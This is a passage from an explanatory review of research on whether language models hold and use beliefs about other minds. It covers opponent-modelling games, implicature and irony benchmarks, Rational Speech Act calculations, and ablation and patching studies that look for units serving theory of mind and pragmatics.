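The best response depends on the player's belief about how often the opponent plays A. If the opponent plays A 28 per cent of the time, action A earns 0.28 × 3.7 + 0.72 × 9.1, or about 7.6 points, and action B earns 5.4. If the opponent plays A 63 per cent of the time, action A earns 5.7 and action B earns 6.9.

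In about 95 per cent of games, the model would have had a higher expected score if it had chosen the best action given its internal estimates. This figure can make the model's play look worse than it was, because the researchers compared a definite choice with the probabilities the model gave to each action. Even a model that gave the better action a probability of 99 per cent would have a slightly lower expected score than one that chose it with certainty.

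The size of the loss is more informative. Llama's own play covered only 34.4 per cent of the distance between random and optimal scores, while best responses to its internal estimates would have covered about 97.5 per cent. Replacing Llama's probabilities with its single most likely action did not change the conclusion.

Some of the loss was a surface failure. Llama often gave the best response a probability above 90 per cent when it was A, but usually a much lower one when it was B. The preference followed the letter A even when the researchers changed the order of the options. This bias resembles Qwen3-0.6B's bias towards YES in the logic test, and it isn't evidence of whether the model understood its opponent.

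The researchers also steered the hidden states along the directions the probes had found. In the repeated games, this moved the model's play towards what it would do against the corresponding opponent in around 70 per cent of trials, compared with 50 per cent by chance. For gpt-oss-20B in poker, the effect was close to chance. Sobotka and colleagues concluded that internal beliefs only weakly influence the models' actions.

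### Could the probe be reading the wrong direction?

One objection is that the probe may capture only part of the representation of the opponent that the models act on. Steering that part would then have little effect even if the models did act on their beliefs.

Sobotka and colleagues reply that their main evidence, the comparison of scores, does not depend on steering or any other change inside the model. Whatever the model used, its hidden state contained an estimate that would have supported much better play. Later layers take weighted sums of hidden states, as a linear probe does, so the estimate was in a form they could easily use. If the representation behind the model's actions did not draw on the estimate, the researchers count that as one way of failing to turn beliefs into actions.

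This shows that the models left useful information unused, but not that they had a belief and ignored it, because the researchers define an internal belief as any accurate estimate a linear probe can recover. The comparison of scores also used the opponent's strategy, the one case where a predictor trained on the prompt did nearly as well as the probe. So the hidden state may have contained little more than a record of past moves, from which the probe calculated the estimate.

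Another result suggests that the models sometimes chose their moves without using the estimates. When the models had to identify the opponent's type from tables of points, the probes were least accurate, yet the larger models chose the best response most often. These larger models may have responded directly to the opponent's past moves and the possible scores.

The models' stated beliefs are better evidence of a failure to act on beliefs, because no probe is involved. Best responses to the stated beliefs would also have scored higher than the models' own play. But a model may work out an opponent's strategy only when asked, so the researchers put the internal estimates into the prompt to make sure the models had the information when they chose. The models' actions changed considerably, but their scores did not consistently improve. A missing belief cannot explain that result, so at least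 some of the failure must occur after the model has the belief, either when it calculates expected scores or when it chooses between the letters.

The prompt required the models to reply with only their chosen action, so they had to compare the expected scores without writing them out. For GPT-5.4 mini, a newer model, the gap largely closed in games with two actions but returned in games with three, which require a longer calculation. If the calculation is the obstacle, models should play well when they can write out the expected scores first. If they calculate the scores correctly and still choose a worse action, the problem is in how they choose.

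## Understanding implied meaning: benchmarks combined with ablation

Understanding what a speaker means often involves theory of mind, because the listener has to work out what the speaker wants or believes. If a language model used the same internal components for both abilities, a single fault could make it both fail false-belief stories and miss irony. Researchers have looked for shared components by combining tests of pragmatic reasoning with ablation.

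In the simplest tests, a model has to decide whether a reply means yes or no. In an example from *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding* (2023), one person asks "Did you leave fingerprints?" and the other replies "I wore gloves". The reply means no, although the speaker never says so. Linguists call a meaning conveyed this way an implicature.

With only two options, a wrong answer reveals little about its cause. Hu, Floyd and colleagues (2022), in *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models*, therefore wrote several wrong options for each question, so that a model's choice would indicate what kind of mistake it had made. In their example of irony, two children are fighting in the back of a car and their father says, "Oh, it is so pleasant here." In their example of an indirect request, Nate is about to leave the house when his wife points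 at a full bag of rubbish and asks, "Are you going out?" The model has to choose what the speaker wants to convey:

| Type of option | The father's remark | The wife's question |
|---|---|---|
| Intended meaning | He does not want to listen to the arguing | She wants Nate to take the rubbish out |
| Literal meaning | He enjoys hearing his children fight | She wants to know Nate's plans |
| Loosely related idea | The air conditioning is keeping them cool | She wants Nate to bring his friends over |

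Some wrong options only echo the wording. In another story, Henry turns off the television and picks up a textbook just before his mother comes in, then tells her he has been reading. One wrong option mentions books she gave him, which relates to reading but not to his lie.

A model that chooses the literal option has probably understood the words but missed the intention. If it tends to choose options that repeat words from the story, it may be matching words. If its choices are spread evenly, it may not have understood the task at all.

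Hu, Floyd and colleagues compared seven models, the newest from 2022, with 374 people. The smallest models did no better than chance. The largest came close to people on some tasks but had trouble with irony, jokes and replies that deliberately break a rule of conversation, for example by changing the subject. When the best model, OpenAI's text-davinci-002, made a mistake, it usually chose the literal option, as people do when they make mistakes. The smallest models' failures are harder to interpret, because the models had to answer with the number of an option, and such demands can hide a small model's abilities.

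Removing the story lowered accuracy on irony more than on any other task, for both people and models. This makes sense because the father's remark would be sincere in a quiet car. But when the researchers shuffled the story's words, the models still did reasonably well on most tasks, so they may have relied on single words such as "fighting" without working out the situation. *PUB* (2024), a larger collection of tests, found that instruction training helped small models most and that models were still below human level.

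### Guessing what a clue means

More recent studies have tested models in communication games. In *On the Same Wavelength* (2025), a speaker gives a clue to a number between 0 and 100 on a scale such as hot to cold, and others guess the number. For 70, one person's clue was "early winter", and other people guessed 76.3 on average. The best models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, guessed about as accurately as people. Guesses by the best model in each family typically had a correlation above 0.9 with the average human guess. However, the models' guesses varied less than people's.

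The study also tested whether models do better with an explicit calculation from the Rational Speech Act framework, a mathematical theory of pragmatic reasoning. It describes a listener who asks why the speaker chose these words and not others. Suppose someone says, "I ate some of the biscuits." Taken literally, this is true whether she ate only some of them or all of them. If L₀(s | u) is the probability that a literal listener gives to situation s after hearing u, and all situations are equally likely beforehand, then

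S₁(u | s) = L₀(s | u) / Σ L₀(s | u′)

is the probability that a speaker in situation s chooses u from the possible utterances u′, and

L₁(s | u) = S₁(u | s) / Σ S₁(u | s′)

is the probability that a pragmatic listener gives to s.

A literal listener who hears "some" gives a probability of 1/2 to every biscuit having been eaten and 1/2 to a few being left, while one who hears "all" is certain that every biscuit was eaten. A speaker who ate every biscuit would therefore say "some" with a probability of 0.5/(0.5 + 1), or 1/3. A speaker who left a few would always say "some", since "all" would be false. A pragmatic listener who hears "some" therefore puts the probability that a few biscuits are left at 1/(1 + 1/3), or 75 per cent.

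In the game, the model's own guesses replaced the literal listener, and the model also suggested alternative clues. The calculation did not significantly improve its guesses as a listener, but it clearly improved its clues as a speaker, even compared with a chain of thought. The models therefore had the information to choose better clues but did not use it well. This may still be a deficit, because comparing possible utterances is arguably the core of pragmatic reasoning.

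In *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression*, Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke (2026) used language models to suggest and evaluate alternative expressions or interpretations, and fixed rules to make the final choice. The models suggested suitable alternatives but were weaker at evaluating them by theoretical criteria, such as which rule of conversation a speaker had broken. That weakness alone is poor evidence of a pragmatic deficit, because many people who understand irony could not name the rule it breaks.

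### Two kinds of "if"

Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models*, found much larger differences between people and models. They tested 25 models and 313 people in four languages on sentences with "if". In one item, Mary had said, "If Paul mows the lawn, he will get 50€," but the lawn has not been mowed. Is it true that Paul got the money? In another, Mary says, "If John is hungry, there is pizza in the oven," but John is not hungry. Is there pizza in the oven?

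Both sentences leave open what happens when the condition is false, so logic alone can't answer either question. But most people take the first to mean that Paul gets paid only if he mows the lawn, and many take the second to mean that there is pizza either way. Morosi and colleagues therefore counted "no" as correct for the money and "yes" for the pizza. People answered "no" to the first about 88 per cent of the time and "yes" to the second about 57 per cent of the time. Models did about as well as people on control questions where the condition was true, but much worse when it was false.

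Most models seemed to apply one rule to both kinds of sentence. Twelve, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, followed strict logic. Eight others, including Llama 3.3 70B, treated every "if" as "only if". Llama 3.3 70B gave the expected answer 97.2 per cent of the time for sentences like the one about the lawn but only 16.7 per cent of the time for those like the one about pizza. Its high score on the lawn sentences is therefore weak evidence of pragmatic reasoning, as is LLaMA2's high score on faux pas stories.

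Morosi and colleagues conclude that models handle literal meaning well but have trouble with what speakers imply. The scoring makes the results for the stricter models less clear. The question begins "Based on what Mary says", which could be asking for strict logic, and 43 per cent of people's answers about pizza did not match the expected one either. A simple check would be to ask the same models what Mary probably wants John to know. Correct answers would suggest that the models can understand what she implies but interpreted the original question more strictly than the researchers intended.

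### Training models to consider what a speaker could have said

In *PRAGREST*, Park, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models to compare what a speaker said with what she would probably have said if she had meant something else. Each model first wrote its own practice problems and removed the poor ones. It then solved the rest with instructions to make this comparison, and the researchers trained it on its successful answers with the instructions removed. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, and the model again judged which answers were correct.

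The training brought Qwen3-14B close to human level on three tests. PragMega contains the questions by Hu, Floyd and colleagues, and Ludwig contains implicatures like the one about gloves. MetoQA tests whether models understand expressions that stand for something related, as when a waiter says "the ham sandwich wants to pay" and means the customer who ordered it.

| | Before training | After general pragmatic training | After training with comparisons | People |
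|---|---|---|---|---|
| PragMega | 81.7% | 84.6% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
| Ludwig | 82.7% | 84.3% | 86.5% | 86.2% |
| MetoQA | 71.8% | 76.2% | 80.3% | 80.0% |

The general training followed the same procedure but only told the model to reason about the meaning in context. It gained 3.0 points on average, compared with 5.5 for the full method, so the comparisons account for less than half of the improvement. On PragMega, where each score has a standard error of almost 3 points, the difference between the two methods could easily be due to chance.

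The kinds of error also changed. Among the Qwen3 models' wrong answers on PragMega, overly literal readings fell from 30 to 15 and missed intentions from 40 to 22, but conclusions that the story did not support became no less common. A model that looks for hidden meanings may avoid literal mistakes and still read too much into a remark.

No person or stronger model supplied the solutions, so the models must already have been able to produce many of the right interpretations. This suggests that they made some of their literal errors because they didn't use an ability they had. Park and colleagues tested only fairly small open models, so the results don't show how well the leading models of December 2026 understand implied meaning.

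### Do the two abilities rise and fall together?

In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) make the fullest attempt to connect these results with theory of mind. They tested 48 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on 16 sets of pragmatic questions and 22 sets of theory-of-mind questions. They took the answer with the highest average log-probability per token as the model's response.

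If theory of mind and pragmatic understanding share mechanisms, models that are good at one should tend to be good at the other. The correlation was 0.68, so differences in theory-of-mind accuracy accounted for about 46 per cent of the variation in pragmatic accuracy (0.68² ≈ 0.46). But larger models do better on most tests, which would produce a correlation even between unrelated abilities.

Tsvilodub and colleagues therefore made two further predictions. One was that, after accounting for a model's size, family and training, its accuracy would not depend on whether a test was about pragmatics or theory of mind. They found no credible difference between the two kinds of test (estimate −0.03, 95 per cent interval −0.74 to 0.67). But the interval is wide. If it is on the log-odds scale, which such regressions normally use, the odds of a correct answer could be about half as high or twice as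 high for one kind of test as for the other. Equal accuracy also wouldn't show that the two kinds of test rely on shared mechanisms, because accuracy depends on how hard the questions are.

The other prediction is more informative. The researchers built two statistical models of pragmatic accuracy, both of which included a language model's size and training. One added the language model's average score on the theory-of-mind tests. The other added its average score on two tests of general language ability, BLiMP (telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones) and SNLI (judging whether one sentence follows from another). The researchers then left out one result at a time and measured how much probability each statistical model gave it. The statistical model with theory-of-mind scores did better, by a total of 16.1 in log-probability.

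This is evidence of a specific connection, but the comparison favours theory of mind. An average over 22 sets of questions contains less random error than an average over two, so it can predict better even if the underlying abilities are equally related to pragmatic ability. Many of the theory-of-mind questions also share a format with the pragmatic ones, a short story followed by several answers, and one set, about faux pas, concerns what people say to each other. A fairer control would use a similar number of stories that don't involve social reasoning.

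### Finding units that respond to other minds

Tsvilodub and colleagues looked for shared components directly by adapting functional localization. Neuroscientists use this method to find brain regions that respond more strongly to stories about outdated beliefs than to stories about outdated photographs or signs.

The researchers had GPT-5 write 1,400 test items modelled on those from earlier brain studies, in four collections:

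- **Beliefs and desires.** Tom leaves his keys in a bowl, and Mia moves them to a drawer while he is out. The control stories include one about printed bus timetables that are out of date.
- **Communicative intent.** A character speaks ironically or deceptively. In the control stories, the remark is literal or has nothing to do with the situation.
- **Economic games.** The model has to explain why a player rejected an offer. The control question only asks how much money the player will have.
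- **Moral intent.** A character knowingly harms someone. In the control story, a character accidentally suffers from her own decision.

A unit here is one number in a hidden state. For each unit, the researchers compared its activity just before the answer on the main stories and the control stories, using

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(v₁/n₁ + v₂/n₂),

where m is the average activity, v the variance and n the number of stories. Suppose a unit averages 1.2 on 200 stories about beliefs and desires and 0.9 on 400 control stories, with a variance of 0.64 in both. Then t is about 4.3, which would rarely happen by chance.

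In each of 20 models, the researchers selected the units whose activity differed significantly between the two kinds of story, up to 1 per cent of all units, and set them to zero. They compared the results with a control ablation, which switched off the same number of units whose activity hardly differed. They tested each model only on questions where it did better than chance when intact.

### Six predictions

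If theory of mind and pragmatics share units, switching off the selected units should harm both abilities, and harm them more than the control ablation does. General language ability should suffer less. Averaged over all models and ways of selecting units, the results were:

| Prediction | Estimate (95% interval) | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| Theory of mind gets worse | 0.25 (0.14 to 0.35) | Yes |
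| It suffers more than under the control ablation | 0.06 (0.02 to 0.11) | Yes |
| Pragmatics gets worse | 0.30 (0.20 to 0.39) | Yes |
| It suffers more than under the control ablation | 0.07 (0.02 to 0.12) | Yes |
| General language ability does not get worse | 0.13 (−0.10 to 0.35) | No credible decrease |
| Pragmatics suffers more than general language ability | 0.17 (−0.07 to 0.41) | No |

The last result is a serious problem for the claim that the units specifically serve social reasoning. The interval for damage to general language ability reaches 0.35, so the data are compatible with equal damage to language, theory of mind and pragmatics. The two rows on language show only that any damage was too uncertain to establish, not that language was unharmed.

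The difference from the control ablation is also small. If the estimates are on the same scale, switching off the control units did about three-quarters as much damage as switching off the selected ones. Setting any large group of units to zero may disrupt a model, whatever information they carry.

The results also varied between the four collections. Only ablating the units found with stories about beliefs and desires or about economic games harmed both abilities credibly more than ablating their controls did. Ablating the units from the economic games also harmed general language ability, so only the beliefs and desires collection fits the expected pattern reasonably well.

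The units found with stories about communicative intent should have been the most relevant to pragmatics, but ablating them did not have the predicted effect. Tsvilodub and colleagues call this puzzling. One possible reason is that the main and control stories had different correct answers. The model had to say whether a remark was literal, ironic, deceptive or meaningless, and the right answer was always "ironic" or "deceptive" in the main stories and never in the control stories. Many of the selected units were in the last layers, where a model prepares its next word. The method may therefore have found units for producing those answers instead of units for understanding the speaker.

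The researchers also tested 13 of the models on other kinds of reasoning. In one task, the model reads which objects are in which boxes and has to name the contents of one box. Switching off the selected units generally reduced performance on this task at least as much as on theory of mind and pragmatics, but reduced performance on analogies less. At least some of the units may therefore keep track of objects. That would fit the evidence that models use the same attention heads for outdated beliefs and outdated photographs.

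### Why an earlier search found little

Earlier studies used far fewer stories. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) used localization to find units that language models need for language tasks. When they tried the same approach for theory of mind, switching off the selected units affected performance on a theory-of-mind test in some models but not others.

Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, extended the search to 16 models, including five that also process images. They compared ten false-belief stories with ten about outdated photographs and switched off the 1 per cent of units whose activity differed most between the two sets. This did not harm theory of mind significantly more than switching off random units or the least active ones. Switching off units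 selected by comparing hard and easy sums harmed theory of mind more than switching off those selected with the stories.

The small number of stories could explain the failure. With ten stories of each kind, the unit in the earlier example would have a t of only 0.84. About two in five units with no real difference would reach that value by chance, so the test could easily miss a genuine theory-of-mind unit. But the number of stories may not be the only reason the two studies got different results. Jamaa and colleagues also scored the answers that models wrote, whereas Tsvilodub and colleagues compared probabilities, and the two studies used different control units.

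### Stronger evidence for separate social units

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) found a clearer separation with a different method. They gave 46 tasks on language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning to six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. Each task consisted of pairs of problems that differ in one detail and therefore have different answers. For example, Ali feels joyful after winning a competition but sad after losing one.

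The researchers then used attribution patching, which estimates what would happen if they replaced a neuron's activation with its value from the other problem:

change in margin ≈ (new activation − old activation) × g.

Here g is the gradient, which measures how strongly the margin between the two answers responds to a small change in that neuron. If the new activation is 0.5 lower and g is 2, the estimated change in the margin is −1. This approximation lets researchers estimate the importance of all neurons without patching each one separately.

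The researchers selected the most important 0.1 per cent of neurons for each task and tested them by replacing their activations. Replacing the activations for one social task lowered accuracy on other social tasks by 7.9 percentage points on average, compared with 2.0 points on tasks from other areas. For language tasks, accuracy fell by 20.4 points on other language tasks and by less than 0.5 points on tasks from other areas. Social reasoning thus depended partly on its own neurons, although the effect was smaller than in the other three areas.

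These results make it more plausible that models have components for social reasoning that are not simply part of their language processing. They can be reconciled with the evidence for shared attention heads, because Han, Andreas and colleagues examined neurons in the feedforward networks, and a model could use general heads to fetch information and more specialised neurons to process it. The language tasks covered grammar and word meaning, and the social tasks covered emotions, beliefs, relationships and norms. None tested irony or implicature, so we do not know which group of neurons a model would need for those.

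### From shared units to the cause of a failure

If theory of mind and pragmatics depend on the same units, a model that fails at both may have a single underlying problem. But even if ablating those units makes a working model fail, that does not show why another model fails, or why the same model fails on a different question. When a model takes the father's remark about the pleasant car literally, its theory-of-mind units may be working properly, and the mistake may arise when it chooses between the options.

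A better diagnosis would start with questions that the model gets wrong. Researchers could change the story or the question and see what helps:

| Change | What success would suggest |
|---|---|
| Reorder or relabel the options | The answer format caused the failure |
| Add that the father is tired of the noise | The model had not inferred his feelings but can use them to interpret the remark |
| Ask how the father feels | The model can infer his feelings but does not use them to interpret the remark |

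The first two changes produce matched versions of a problem, so researchers could patch between a version the model failed and one it solved. Han, Andreas and colleagues used only problems where a model had solved both versions, but attribution patching would work here too, with the margin between the intended and the literal meaning as the metric. It would show which units best explain the difference between success and failure, and whether they overlap with the theory-of-mind units.

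The next step would be to copy only the theory-of-mind units from the solved version into the failed one. If the solved version states the father's feelings and the patch corrects the answer, that would suggest the model had failed to infer them. If the two versions differ only in format and a patch in the last layers is enough to correct the answer, a surface failure is more likely.

As a control, copying the same number of units that track objects or process grammar should help less. The patch also shouldn't change how the model interprets sincere remarks, such as the same words spoken by a father whose children are asleep.

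The same method could test whether a model's failures on false-belief stories and irony questions have a common cause. Researchers would identify the units that, when patched, correct its answers about the stories, then patch those units in the irony questions. If this also corrected the irony answers, while patching the units for tracking objects did not, the two failures would probably have the same source.
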